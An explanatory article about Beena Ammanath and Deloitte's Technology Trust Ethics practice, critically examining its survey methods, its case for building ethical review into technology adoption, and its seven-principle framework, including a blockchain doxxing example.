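# Beena Ammanath on ethics for emerging technologies at Deloitte

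## Ammanath and Deloitte's Technology Trust Ethics practice

Beena Ammanath is a computer scientist and an executive at Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm. She heads the Deloitte AI Institute, the firm's centre for research on artificial intelligence in business, and wrote the book *Trustworthy AI* (2022). She also led Technology Trust Ethics (TTE), a practice in Deloitte's US firm. Its staff applied Deloitte's AI ethics approach to quantum computing, extended reality (virtual, augmented and mixed reality), blockchain, robotics and other technologies. Ammanath argues that companies should build ethical review into the adoption of any new technology, checking what harm it could do and who answers for that harm before they start using it and for as long as they use it.

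### Career

Ammanath holds bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science and an MBA. She worked for General Electric, Thomson Reuters, British Telecom, Bank of America, the broker E\*Trade and several start-ups, and by 2019 she was global vice president for AI and digital transformation at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. In *Learn more about the Business Leader- Technology Playmaker of the Year*, an interview the company published that year, she recalled the industry moving over thirty years from transactional databases to data warehouses and then to big data. She said that people find it easy to stay relevant as technologies change if they focus more on the results a technology can bring than on the technique. By then she had also founded Humans for AI, a non-profit that works to bring more women and a more diverse workforce into the field.

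She joined Deloitte in 2019. A staff profile, Deloitte's *Benna Ammanath* (the misspelling is the firm's), says she joined as executive director of the AI Institute, but Deloitte did not launch the institute until 24 June 2020. In its announcement, Deloitte (2020) described a network of academics, start-ups, investors and research groups that would help companies find uses for AI and put them into practice. Deloitte already had a Trustworthy AI framework, a list of qualities that an AI system ought to have, and it also wanted the institute to bring in outside ethicists to help design similar policies.

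*Trustworthy AI* is a practical business guide to the same subject for organisations that develop or use AI. Ammanath followed it in 2023 with *Zero Latency Leadership*, which extends the advice to leaders' decisions about technology in general, according to the management-ideas organisation Thinkers50.

### The practice and its place in the firm

Before Technology Trust Ethics, Deloitte had a programme called Trustworthy and Ethical Technology. In December 2020 Ammanath co-signed the foreword to the World Economic Forum's *Ethics by Design* (2020) as executive director of both that programme and the AI Institute. A year later the programme's US leader was Catherine Bannister, a Deloitte managing director, who set out its methods with her colleague Jessica Sierra in *Ethical technology is a team sport* (2021). They describe an "ethical tech check" that Deloitte's own product teams had created,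 a structured investigation of the ethical concerns each technology might raise, with rules for what a team should do when a project looked risky. Deloitte also trained staff to work through questions adapted from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. Staff first set down the technology's goals and the people it affects, then the ethical problems they can foresee. To catch anything they missed, they look at the case again from the standpoint of rights, fairness, overall benefit, the common good and virtue, and then recommend what to do.

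Deloitte presented TTE as a new initiative in 2022. The wording of these documents suggests that it grew out of the earlier programme, though none of them states this. Bannister's 2021 biography describes her as applying ethical techniques to "our own technologies, processes, and people" and helping those efforts "take root across society", and both phrases reappear in the 2022 foreword that introduces TTE.

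The practice belonged to Deloitte's US Purpose Office, which brought the firm's commitments on diversity, climate change and education under one executive, Kwasi Mitchell, a chemist by training and Deloitte's first US chief purpose officer. By September 2024 the office had become the "US Purpose & DEI Office" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In a press release that month, *Concerns Around Ethical Risks of Generative AI Remain High Amid Increased Adoption* (2024), Deloitte said the practice aimed to embed ethical decision-making in the development and use of emerging technology, to build trust in it and spread its opportunities more fairly.

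Deloitte (2023) listed five kinds of work by the practice. It published a framework for judging the ethics of a technology, trained Deloitte's staff, wrote research for business readers, and worked with outside groups such as the Data & Trust Alliance, an association of companies that develops rules for using data and AI. It also had controls for reviewing the ethics of Deloitte's own processes and technologies, under a committee of the firm's leaders. These reviews come closest to what Ammanath recommends to everyone else, but Deloitte's announcement does not include the number of reviews or an example of a project they changed. In the ZDNET interview *How Deloitte navigates ethics in the AI-driven workforce*, Ammanath said that her team had released a foundational course in 2023 to teach employees to spot and reduce ethical risks in technology.

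Deloitte sells advice, so it stands to gain when companies decide they need advice about ethics. It announced in 2020 that the AI Institute would work with ethicists to "raise awareness and provide services". The World Economic Forum paper calls Trustworthy and Ethical Technology an "offering", a consultancy term for something it sells. The firm also had an AI product, Model Insights, a Deloitte-branded tool for monitoring and validating clients' AI models. ExecutiveGov's *Deloitte Partners With Chatterbox To Create Ethical AI Technology* covered the launch and quoted Ammanath saying the tool would help clients put the Trustworthy AI framework into action.

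Mitchell was open about the commercial side of the Purpose Office when he took it over in 2021. In LEADERS magazine's *Driving Impact* interview, he called purpose "a business imperative" and said the office would help shape how Deloitte goes to market and serves its clients. He also expected it to give staff more meaningful work, which matters to a firm whose main asset is its people. Deloitte therefore has a commercial interest in the practice's survey finding that most companies have no ethical principles for new technologies, since those companies are possible clients. The finding may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look closely at how Deloitte defined its terms and whom it asked.

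### What Deloitte counts as an emerging technology

In all three of its survey reports, Deloitte defines emerging technologies as "digitally enabled tools representing new and significant developments" within a field, and sorts them into seven categories:

- **Cognitive technologies:** AI, including machine learning, language processing and, from 2023, generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.
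- **Digital reality:** virtual, augmented and mixed reality, together with speech recognition and computer vision (software that interprets images).
- **Ambient experiences:** voice assistants, wearable devices that use AI, and devices built into a person's surroundings.
- **Autonomous vehicles:** self-driving cars, aircraft and ships.
- **Quantum computing:** computing based on quantum physics, for tasks such as simulation, optimisation, search and the factoring of numbers.
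- **Distributed ledgers:** blockchains and similar records shared among many computers, with the cryptocurrencies and digital tokens that depend on them.
- **Robotics:** mobile robots, and also "robotic process automation", which is software that does repetitive office work.

The surveys have no separate category for biometrics, the physical or behavioural measurements that can identify a person. Facial recognition would fall under digital reality because it relies on computer vision, and voice recognition would fall there too. A heartbeat or gait recorded by a smart watch would fall under ambient experiences, and the software that matches any of these to a name is a cognitive technology. A respondent worried about biometric identification could therefore have chosen any of these three categories, and no figure in the surveys measures that worry separately.

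Other categories are loosely defined too. Deloitte puts "ambient computing" under digital reality, although ambient experiences are a separate category, and it counts some uses of quantum computers for machine learning as quantum computing. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, the only example of robotics is the office software, so a respondent who went by the examples would have been judging that software rather than a robot that moves around a warehouse.

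### The three surveys

The practice published its research in three editions of *State of Ethics and Trust in Technology*. Each combined interviews with a survey of business and technical professionals who develop, manage or use emerging technologies.

| Edition | Interviews | Questions | Respondents | In North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19 | 51 | 1,794 | 1,159 (65%) |
| 2023 | 26, including 9 within Deloitte | 64 | 1,716 | 1,100 (64%) |
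| 2024 | 26, including 11 within Deloitte | 61 | 1,848 | 1,312 (71%) |

Mitchell and Ammanath wrote the first edition of *State of Ethics and Trust in Technology* (2022) and signed its foreword together, he as chief purpose officer and she as US Technology Trust Ethics leader. Their team interviewed industry specialists, formed hypotheses from the interviews and wrote a questionnaire to test them. It covered which technologies a company used, which ethical standards it applied to them and how it wrote those standards down. Mitchell and Ammanath included AI but concentrated on technologies that companies had made less use of.

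That emphasis did not last. The second edition, Deloitte's *State of Ethics and Trust in Technology* (2023), came out after generative AI had reached the mass market, and much of it concerns chatbots and the models behind them. Ammanath wrote it with two colleagues, Lori Lewis and Jacob Goodling. Nine of their 26 interviewees sat on the practice's own steering committee, so some of the people who oversaw the practice also supplied evidence for its advice. (Deloitte later gave the number of respondents for that year as 1,717, one more than in the edition itself.)

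Ammanath's part in the third edition, Deloitte's *State of Ethics and Trust in Technology* (2024), is less clear. Lara Abrash, the chair of Deloitte US, is the only person who signs the foreword. The "Authorship and acknowledgements" page lists Ammanath with Abrash, Lewis and Goodling, and divides the credit between "business leadership" and "research leadership". She can fairly be called one of the credited authors, but the page does not show who wrote what. Her title there is leader of the AI Institute and of Trustworthy AI, with no mention of TTE. The team ran the survey between 2 April and 14 May 2024, and this time 11 of the 26 interviewees came from the steering committee.

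All three surveys share some weaknesses. Respondents work with the technologies they are judging, and they describe their own employers. Most live in North America (about 65% in 2022, and more in 2024). In 2024, the largest group, 44%, worked in technology, media and telecommunications. Deloitte describes the samples of 2022 and 2023 as a "statistically significant population", but statistical significance applies to results, such as a difference between two groups, and a large sample can still be unrepresentative. In its notes on method, Deloitte does not explain how it recruited respondents. In the notes for 2022 and 2023, it says the purpose of the analysis was to "validate hypotheses and support the white paper's key arguments", although a test should also be able to show that a hypothesis is wrong.

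Respondents to Deloitte's 2022 survey may have described their employers too kindly. 75% said that their company "encouraged and praised" employees who flagged ethical concerns, 25% reported a neutral response, and 0% said that their company discouraged it. The zero is probably rounded, because Deloitte described the 1% who reported discouragement in 2023 as three times the previous year's number. Even so, a third of one percent would be about six people out of 1,794. Elsewhere in the same report, Mitchell and Ammanath cite an older study in which one in three workers had left a job over ethical concerns. The two questions differ, and employees can object to a company's conduct without being silenced, but it is hard to believe that almost no company in so large a sample discourages complaints.

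Comparisons between years also need care. The ratio of technical to business roles among respondents went from 71–29 in 2022 to roughly even in 2024, so changes in the answers may partly reflect changes in who responded. Deloitte has also misreported its own earlier results. In 2023 it wrote that "responsible" had come first among seven ethical principles, "as with last year", but the 2022 edition put "safe and secure" first. So did Deloitte's press release at the time, which MarTech Series' *Deloitte Survey* reprinted. The 2023 edition's own figures for 2022 also contradict the claim, with "responsible" at 16% and "private" at 19%. Each year's edition is the safer source for that year's results.

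### The practice in 2026

Deloitte announced the survey in 2022 as an annual one. A web search found no fourth edition, so the 2024 report appears to be the latest.

Ammanath's own role has moved back towards AI. Her recent Deloitte profile, *Beena Ammanath*, as of September 2026, lists her as leader of the AI Institute, the Deloitte AI Academy and an AI Incubator, and leaves out the technology ethics practice. An older Deloitte profile of the same title, still online in July 2026, has her leading "Trustworthy Tech Ethics". The change may date from 2024, when Deloitte's press release on the third survey gave her the same AI titles as the report did. Outside the firm, Compliance Week's *Deloitte survey*, an article about that survey, called her the leader of the ethics practice, and Thinkers50 still does in a biography that records an honour for 2025.

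The office around the practice has also changed. In February 2025 Deloitte US told staff that it would "sunset" its diversity goals, annual diversity report and DEI programming, according to The Irish Times' *Deloitte asks consultants to US government to remove gender pronouns from emails* (2025). Mitchell, who built the Purpose Office, now runs a global consulting business in technology and transformation, according to Deloitte's *Kwasi Mitchell*. Neither these changes nor a missing line in a biography is evidence that Deloitte closed the practice.

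Deloitte has continued to publish rules on the subject, revising its *Ethical technology guiding principles* in October 2025. According to her recent profile, Ammanath also sits on the board of the World Economic Forum's Centre for Trustworthy Technology, a non-profit that Deloitte helped to found in 2023. Its remit includes technologies other than AI, such as blockchain, quantum computing and the metaverse.

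## The case for building ethical review into technology adoption

Ammanath's case for ethical review runs through her interviews and the reports that she and her colleagues wrote at Deloitte. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies adopt new technologies faster than governments and standards bodies write rules for them.
2. It costs less to prevent harm than to repair it.
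3. Companies that build or use a technology must therefore act before regulators do.
4. Acting early also pays, because customers and employees put more trust in the company.
5. Ethical review therefore belongs in every phase of a technology's life, from design to use.

### Adoption ahead of the rules

In *An Outlook on AI Ethics with Beena Ammanath*, an interview on the Pondering AI podcast, Ammanath described three kinds of work happening at once. Researchers develop the core technology, businesses apply it to real problems, and other people work out its effects beyond business value, such as risks to health and gaps in policy. She compared this to setting speed limits while the car is already moving and engineers are still developing the engine.

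Generative AI is the best evidence for the premise. In Deloitte's 2023 survey, 65% of respondents said that their company used it internally, while 56% said that their company had no ethical principles for it or that they were unsure whether it did. Commenting on these results in Esther Shein's *Deloitte* (2023), a TechRepublic article, Ammanath said that adoption was "outpacing the development of ethical principles" and that the two should ideally go "hand-in-hand". In the 2024 survey, internal use had risen to 78%, and 53% of respondents answered "no" or "unsure" when asked whether their company had any ethical standards for developing emerging technologies.

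Laws on privacy, discrimination and fraud apply to new technologies as they do to any other tool a company uses. Deloitte's 2023 edition mentions four US agencies that had asserted their authority over harmful AI products that April. But companies usually lack detailed rules for applying general laws to a particular product. Such rules are slow to arrive, which Mitchell and Ammanath attribute mainly to the difficulty and cost of writing them for complex technologies that keep changing.

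Ammanath told Pondering AI that she encountered such a gap at a jet engine manufacturer. Her team was analysing engine data to predict failures so that a service engineer could prevent flight delays. The data also showed how pilots flew, including rough handling that wore the engines out, and there was interest in using it to evaluate the pilots. The team asked the US aviation regulator for guidelines, but it had none. They decided not to share the data because judging pilots had not been the project's purpose. The airline improved its training instead.

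### Preventing harm and repairing it

A company can drop a risky feature before launch. After launch, it may have to compensate people, answer lawsuits and win back customers, and it cannot undo some harms, such as a leak of private data. Deloitte's reports give two figures for the cost of ethical failures, but both measure something narrower or vaguer than their context suggests.

In 2022, Mitchell and Ammanath cited an estimate that ethical missteps by technology companies had cost $70 billion in fines and mitigation "in recent years". Shein (2022) repeated it in *Ethical principles governing emerging tech are lacking in most organizations*. The number comes from an opinion article by Greg Adamson, a consultant on technology risk and an associate professor at the University of Melbourne. Deloitte cites the 2018 version, which is now online as Trellis' *Ethical lapses cost companies millions*.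 Adamson wrote there that "some companies" had incurred the $70 billion through their choices about "ethics and technology failures". He gave no source and named neither the companies nor the years, so readers cannot check the sum or tell how much of it better review would have saved. Mitchell and Ammanath also cite a second copy of the same article, BRINK News' *Ethical Lapses Cost Companies Millions. An Ethical Workforce Can Help*, for a separate claim that companies lose profits when they ignore changes in what employees and consumers value.

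The other figure appears in Deloitte's 2023 edition, in a chapter on the need for ethics in emerging technologies. Deloitte wrote that workplace misconduct had cost US businesses $20 billion in 2021. The number comes from *The Trust Gap*, a report by Vault Platform, which ExpertClick (2021) describes as a "workplace misconduct reporting platform". Vault commissioned a poll of 2,000 British and American office workers about bullying, harassment, discrimination, fraud and similar conduct. Of the US workers who had experienced misconduct in the previous year, 14% had left their jobs. Vault combined this with an average hiring cost of $4,000 to get $20.2 billion. The figure is an estimate of what US employers spent on replacing staff. It isn't specific to technology, and it leaves out harm to customers and the public.

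Even with a reliable total, showing that prevention is cheaper would require the cost of the reviews and the share of harms they would have caught, and Deloitte gives neither. The premise is still plausible, but prevention is cheapest early on, when companies know the least about what to prevent. The British technology scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

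The dilemma is a serious objection to a single review before launch, but a much weaker one to repeated reviews. Ammanath's team had not set out to monitor pilots. They noticed the possibility after exploring the data, when they could still decide what to do with it. Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily reverse if they turn out badly, and a small trial is one way to follow that advice. Repeated review does not remove the dilemma, though, because an audit may find a harm only after millions of people rely on the product.

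Ammanath tells engineers to ask how their work could go wrong. This is an example of anticipatory ethics, the practice of judging a technology by its possible consequences, which some philosophers distrust. In "If and Then" (2007), an essay on nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that such speculation starts with an "if" and soon treats a remote possibility as something about to happen, which draws attention away from present problems. Some of Deloitte's examples are open to this criticism. Mitchell and Ammanath list "Quantum computing could help stop human trafficking" among the potential benefits of emerging technologies without explaining how. Ammanath's question works better when a team asks it about a product it is building, as hers did with the engine data.

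### Acting before regulators

Mitchell and Ammanath advise companies to write their own principles until regulators, academics and standards bodies have covered every category of technology. Ammanath told Shein that companies cannot count on the technology to protect private data and must set up safeguards themselves. A company that adopts a tool decides what data goes into it and who sees the results, so it has a responsibility it cannot pass on to the supplier.

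Self-regulation is weak because the company judges its own conduct and can relax its rules when they become expensive. In Vault Platform's poll, 37% of US office workers thought their employer would ignore at least one form of misconduct if dealing with it was likely to hurt profits or reputation. Of the US managers Vault polled who were responsible for personnel and compliance, 30% said the same of their own organisations. Competition adds to the problem because, unless a law binds both companies, a careless one can gain an advantage by skipping reviews that its careful rival pays for.

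Deloitte's 2023 edition uses cryptocurrency as a warning about self-regulation: innovation flourished with little regulation at first, the industry crashed in 2022 after serious ethical missteps, and governments then imposed heavy rules. The share of respondents who favoured a larger government role in setting ethical standards was 61% in 2022, 71% in 2023 and 69% in 2024. Support in 2024 was lower in North America (63%) than in the other regions, which averaged 86%.

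In the 2024 survey, 74% of respondents favoured collaboration between government and business on defining standards and 60% favoured regulation, but only 39% favoured financial penalties. Deloitte likewise encourages companies to form partnerships so that they can "proactively meet and shape regulations". Companies know things about their products that legislators need to learn, but they may also use their involvement to weaken the rules. The premise is most convincing if it means that companies should act before laws are passed and then accept those laws.

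### Whether ethics pays

Few companies seem to adopt ethics policies in order to grow. Deloitte's 2024 survey asked for the most important reason to have ethical technology policies, with these results:

| Main reason | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 34% |
| Standards of conduct | 22% |
| Company culture | 20% |
| Reputation and brand protection | 15% |
| Value to society | 7% |
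| Revenue growth | 3% |

The question was about motives, so this does not refute the premise. A policy written to satisfy a regulator may still attract customers, and a company that avoids fines or protects its brand saves money. But Deloitte concedes that companies may "lack evidence of how ethical practices translate into positive business outcomes". It also suggests that some companies have no standards because nobody has made a strong business case for having them.

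Deloitte's own evidence is thin. Its 2023 edition cites an article on Investopedia, a financial education website, for the claim that ethical companies are more profitable. It also cites a study in which employees of companies involved in ethical breaches lost an average of half their cumulative earnings over the following decade, compared with workers elsewhere. Deloitte uses this finding to explain why unethical companies struggle to keep staff, but it also shows that a company's misconduct can harm its workers financially.

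Evidence from the stock market is somewhat better. According to an article in The Conversation, share prices rose by an average of 1.1% within three days of an improvement in a company's ethics rating and fell by 1.6% after a decline. However, the ratings cover companies' reputations in general, and three days is too short to show a lasting gain. The article also reports that shares in the bank TD fell 5.5% the day after news broke of its aggressive sales tactics. Investors were reacting to the news, so the example shows that getting caught is expensive, but not quite that ethical behavior is profitable.

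If companies have a duty not to harm people, Ammanath's conclusion that they should build ethical review into technology adoption does not depend on the review being profitable. If profit were the only reason for ethical review, a company could ignore harm to people who were neither its customers nor its staff, as long as nobody found out.

### What built-in review consists of

Deloitte's 2023 edition sets out a sequence for adopting generative AI, which it also presents as a way to bring in emerging technologies more generally:

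1. Exploration: product owners, engineers and business leaders suggest uses, rank them by expected return and weigh the benefits against the risks.
2. Foundation: the company decides whether to buy the technology, build it or develop it with a partner.
3. Governance: the company defines ethical principles and then more detailed standards, ideally with a central group of experts in charge.
4. Training: employees learn the principles as well as the technical skills.
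5. Pilots: teams try out uses on a small scale and cancel those that fail or carry too much risk.
6. Implementation: the company decides who answers for failures and how it will explain its use of data and the system's reliability.
7. Audit: the company adjusts its policies as harms appear and collects feedback to catch misuse.

The order of the stages does not quite fit the advice to build ethics in from the start. Principles come third, after the company has ranked the uses and chosen how to get the technology. Deloitte does tell companies to check suppliers for ethical principles at the second stage, but a company that has not yet settled its own principles has little to compare theirs with. Starting with governance would make more sense.

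The surveys also covered the tools that companies use to carry out reviews. Most of these were in place at fewer than half of respondents' companies:

| Respondents whose company had | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical review of proposed technology | 48% | 44% | – |
| Ethical review of technology in use | 40% | 44% | – |
| A chief ethics officer or similar role | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| Diverse focus groups to spot ethical problems | 33% | 36% | 36% |
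| Ethics measures in performance reviews | 32% | 35% | – |
| A way for outsiders to report concerns | 45% | 57% | – |

A dash means Deloitte published no figure. The 44% in each review row is 100% minus the 56% of respondents who said in 2023 that their company lacked that kind of review.

In 2022, 79% of respondents said their company had a technology review board, but far fewer said it had an ethical review of new proposals. At least 31% worked for companies that had a board but no such review. Many companies could therefore add ethical questions to meetings they already hold. Ethical reviews of technology already in use were even less common, although a product's effects are easier to see once people are using it.

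Mitchell and Ammanath say that an ethics officer needs executive support, enough staff and money, and accountability when problems arise. They say most ethics officers deal with human misconduct and may not know enough about new technology. Ammanath told Shein that the office "cannot be a temporary priority". The 2024 edition calls the role "increasingly common", but the share of respondents who had an ethics officer barely changed in three years. Among those who had one, 81% thought the role had enough power and 68% said it made them feel more responsible for ethical decisions. Yet only 16% of all respondents named the ethics officer as someone who sets ethical standards, while 67% named executive leadership.

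Of the companies that included ethics in performance reviews in 2023, 62% had supervisors rate employees' ethical judgement, and 23% counted the ethical issues relating to an employee's product. Counting issues could discourage employees from reporting them if each one lowers their rating. In 2022, respondents at companies with ethics-related performance measures said that 81% of reported incidents had been handled appropriately. Mitchell and Ammanath took this as a sign that the measures help, but they gave no figure for companies without them.

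Ammanath said on Pondering AI that she wants companies to train everyone, so that an accountant who uses AI software can recognise a risk and raise it. By 2024, 80% of respondents to Deloitte's survey had mandatory training in technology ethics, but half of all respondents spent only one to four hours a year on it. 70% said training had changed their behaviour while working on technology, but this is weak evidence that the training works because people are not always good judges of their own conduct.

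Deloitte recommends hotlines, anonymous forms and dedicated ethics teams as reporting channels, but these are of little use if people are afraid to use them. In Vault Platform's poll, 87% of US office workers who had never encountered misconduct believed they would report it, but those who had experienced or witnessed it reported only 38% of incidents. Vault sells reporting tools and benefits from this finding, but the gap is large and gives reason to doubt the positive answers Deloitte's respondents gave about how their employers treat complaints.

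### Ethics washing

A company can have all of these tools and still change nothing. Ethics washing means displaying ethical commitments that do not affect what an organisation does. It is a real danger because compliance is prominent among companies' motives, and a company that mainly wants to satisfy a regulator may stop once it has the paperwork. Mitchell and Ammanath warned in 2022 that principles "will remain merely decorative" unless companies build them into daily work. The 2023 edition uses the term "ethics washing" and says that ethics teams need resources, support from leaders and proper authority to avoid it.

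Reviewers' authority should be visible in their decisions, and a company could publish how many projects they examined, changed and stopped. None of the three editions has these figures for the companies surveyed, so the results show how common the tools are but not whether they work. Employees may be growing more sceptical. The share who said they believed their employer's messages about technology ethics fell from 89% in 2023 to 81% in 2024.

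### When to wait

Reviewers also need to be able to say no, rather than only approve a technology with conditions. In Deloitte's 2024 edition, Bill Briggs, the chief technology officer of Deloitte Consulting, advises companies to research a technology and its purpose before deciding whether to use it. Deloitte concludes that the right decision is sometimes to wait or not to act, particularly when nobody has yet researched the risks. This is unusual advice from a firm that helps clients adopt technology. Deloitte also suggests starting with simpler uses, where mistakes do less damage. But waiting can do harm too, since a hospital that puts off a good diagnostic tool may miss illnesses that the tool would have caught.

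Ammanath's second book, the 186-page *Zero Latency Leadership*, emphasises speed, which can be compatible with ethical review because a leader can also decide quickly not to go ahead. "Latency" is the computing term for delay, and in the book's press release, Forbes Books' *Tech Activist and Author Shares Her Vision of the Future of Leadership* (2023), she promises a framework for "making complex decisions at great speed and with purpose". According to the publisher's description, the book helps leaders judge which technologies are relevant and which are not "quite ready for launch". Forbes Books publishes for a fee, so the book's publication doesn't show that independent editors or scholars endorsed its argument.

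The book's subtitle, *Driving Equity, Trust, and Sustainability with Emerging Tech*, suggests a broader test than Deloitte's advice on waiting, which stresses harm to a company's reputation. A product can be popular and profitable and still fail on equity or sustainability. On equity, the press release mentions closing harmful gaps in who adopts new technologies. Ammanath gave an example of unequal knowledge when she said on Pondering AI that her mother would never think to ask how a company might misuse her data. A company that relies on its users to object will therefore hear mostly from those who already understand the technology.

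On sustainability, Deloitte's 2024 edition advises companies to reduce the electricity and water that generative AI consumes. It cites a forecast by the US-based Electric Power Research Institute that data centres could use 4.6% to 9.1% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from about 4% in 2024. One company's share would be small and its customers might never notice it, so a review that considered only reputation could easily leave it out.

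## The seven principles and AI's place among emerging technologies

Reviewers need a list of things to check. Mitchell and Ammanath gave companies one in 2022, the Technology Trust Ethics framework, and described it as a first step in "diagnosing the ethical health of technologies". It has seven principles:

- **Safe and secure:** the technology has protection against risks that could cause physical, emotional, environmental or digital harm, whether to one person or to many.
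- **Private:** the company respects users' privacy, uses and stores data only for the purpose and period it has stated, and lets users opt in or out of sharing their data.
- **Responsible:** people create and operate the technology in a socially responsible way.
- **Robust and reliable:** the technology gives accurate results every time, keeps working despite errors, and soon recovers from misuse or disruptions that nobody foresaw.
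- **Transparent and explainable:** users understand how the company is using the technology, particularly to make decisions, and those decisions are easy to understand, auditable and open to inspection.
- **Accountable:** the company has policies to determine who is responsible for decisions that the technology makes or helps to make.
- **Fair and impartial:** the company designs and operates the technology inclusively, aiming for equitable application, access and outcomes.

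The definition of "responsible" is close to circular. In the 2023 edition, Deloitte added a test that weighs the technology's benefits, such as quality, speed, safety and price, against its potential misuses. In the 2024 edition, it reworded "safe and secure" to protect a technology's users rather than the technology itself. This is closer to what most people mean by safety, but it leaves out people who aren't users, such as a pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car.

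### Subdimensions and extra principles

The framework's diagram also names 26 subdimensions, without defining them. Most clearly belong to one of the principles. "Consensual" and "confidential" are parts of privacy, "interpretable" and "auditable" of transparency, "accessible" and "unbiased" of fairness, and "answerable" and "resolvable" of accountability. A reviewer can turn each one into a question. For a warehouse robot, "predictable" could become "Can workers tell where it will move next?" Other terms are harder to use without a definition. "Autonomous" probably refers to people's freedom to make their own choices, but someone reviewing a self-driving car could easily think it meant the car. Three more labels cover what the company does around the technology: reskilling and education, regulatory compliance and policy, and governance and controls.

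In 2023 Deloitte listed three more principles. "Collaborative" means companies work out standards with their peers, government agencies, academics and standards bodies. "Adaptable" means they review their policies often and respond to feedback. "Controlled" means they check whether people are using the technology as intended, and cut off those who keep misusing it. The diagram in the same edition still had seven, and in 2024 Deloitte returned to seven without explaining why.

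Dropping "collaborative" and "adaptable" made the list more coherent, since those two principles describe how a company writes its rules and most of the others describe the technology. Dropping "controlled" was a bigger loss, because none of the seven principles requires a company to cut off a customer who misuses a sound product. Enforcing such a rule may require watching customers closely, though, which would reduce their privacy.

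### What came from AI ethics

Most of the framework comes from Deloitte's earlier rules for AI. Deloitte (2020) introduced its Trustworthy AI framework with six dimensions: fairness, transparency, responsibility and accountability, security, reliability, and privacy. All six reappear in the 2022 framework, sometimes in nearly the same words. Both versions limit data to its "intended and stated use" and let people opt in or out of sharing it. Ammanath's book *Trustworthy AI* has much the same list, according to Deloitte's announcement of the book.

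The main change separated responsibility from accountability. In 2020 both terms covered who answers for an AI system's output, such as the developer, the product manager or the chief executive. Accountability kept that meaning in 2022, while "responsible" came to mean a duty to society. Mitchell and Ammanath also added emotional and environmental harm to the definition of safety, and a time limit to the rule on storing data. Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI on a positive note* uses the six-part version. Its diagram includes AI governance and regulatory compliance, which resemble two of the three extra labels in the newer diagram.

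Some of the principles' wording fits AI better than other technologies. The definitions of transparency and accountability both concern decisions, so they suit software that approves loans better than a blockchain, which mostly records transactions, or a virtual reality headset, which displays images. A reviewer can still ask who is accountable for these technologies, but has to reinterpret the definition first.

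### Whether principles transfer

Mitchell and Ammanath offer this list for every emerging technology. Yet in the same report they write that "we cannot apply" ethical principles from one category, such as AI, to another, such as distributed ledgers, because the same set often does not fit. Deloitte repeated the warning in 2023, calling it "inadvisable" to apply principles for quantum computing, for example, to autonomous vehicles. Taken literally, the warning counts against a framework that Deloitte had adapted from AI.

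Ammanath has also argued that much does carry over between technologies. In a 2022 Deloitte article on quantum computing, she and her colleague Scott Buchholz told leaders that they would not have to start from scratch, because ethical frameworks for technology already exist and many of the key considerations "are generalizable to quantum computing". On Pondering AI, she hoped that lessons from AI would inform the adoption of quantum computing and of virtual and augmented reality, but also explained why ethical evaluations are not one-size-fits-all.

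These positions are compatible if the framework supplies common questions and each technology needs its own rules. For example, "Who could this harm?" is a sensible question about a headset or a ledger, but "Retrain the model if it makes more errors for one group than another" is a rule only for systems that learn from data. Deloitte's publications support this reading. Bannister and Sierra wrote in 2021 that a company's terms for ethical decision-making should be "applicable to any technology", and Mitchell and Ammanath tell companies to use the seven principles as a starting point for a set of their own. They seem to contradict themselves because they call both the general list and the specific rules "principles".

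The survey answers also suggest that priorities depend on the technology. In 2023, 7% of respondents ranked privacy as the most important principle for their organisation, down from 19% the year before, but privacy was the most common concern about generative AI. In 2024, 36% chose "safe and secure" as the top principle, while 40% chose data privacy as their top concern about generative AI. The two questions offered different answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

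It is less clear how specific the rules should be. In her ZDNET interview, Ammanath said that the approach to an ethical framework for AI "will be unique for each organization", and in Deloitte's 2024 press release she called for "specific, evolved ethical frameworks". A company that followed this advice fully could end up with separate rules for every technology, product and use, which few employees would remember. The five guiding principles that Deloitte revised in 2025 for its own people are much more general: follow the law, benefit society, respect privacy, promote inclusion and avoid bias, and make design transparent. None is specific to one kind of technology, so an employee working on a blockchain would need to find more detailed rules elsewhere.

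### The blockchain example

Mitchell and Ammanath illustrate the transfer problem with a major company that develops blockchain technology. An executive there said the company had no ethical principles for blockchain and loosely applied its AI principles instead. A blockchain stores records in linked blocks, with copies on many computers. Each block contains a code calculated from the block before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link and the other computers reject the change. This protects payment records from tampering, but it also makes any illicit content permanent. In that case, the company could not meet an AI principle such as user safety. The executive acknowledged this and had no solution.

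Suppose that the content is a private person's home address, which someone has posted to expose them to harassment. This is doxxing, which Mitchell and Ammanath list among the potential misuses of blockchain. Applying the seven principles gives these results:

| Principle | Result |
|---|---|
| Safe and secure | Fails. The person remains at risk for as long as others can read the entry. |
| Private | Fails. The person never agreed to share the address and cannot withdraw it. |
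| Robust and reliable | Met, but this makes the harm worse, because the ledger preserves the address as faithfully as a payment. |
| Transparent and explainable | Helps a little. The company can warn users that entries are permanent, but a ledger open to inspection also exposes the address. |
| Accountable | Helps. Someone has the job of responding to the victim, even though they cannot delete the entry. |
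| Responsible | Helps before launch, when the company can weigh this misuse against the benefits and change the design. |
| Fair and impartial | Helps a little. It prompts the company to ask who is most exposed, such as people hiding from a violent partner. |

If a chatbot gave out the same address, the company running it could filter its answers or take it offline. A rule for AI might therefore require companies to remove harmful content soon after a complaint, but that rule would not work on a ledger that does not allow removal.

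The wording of the principles also leaves gaps. Deloitte's privacy principle forbids storing data beyond the stated period, but a ledger company could comply by stating that it stores data for ever. The privacy principle and the 2024 version of the safety principle refer only to users, and the victim may never have used the ledger.

Deloitte does not propose a rule for ledgers. A useful one would be to keep personal data and uploaded files off the ledger from the start. The company would store them in an ordinary database, where it can delete them, and put only a code calculated from each file on the ledger, to show whether the file has changed. It could also hide reported entries in its own apps. Neither measure is complete, because people can often read and write to a public ledger without the company's software. The company should therefore decide before launch whether it needs a public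 ledger.

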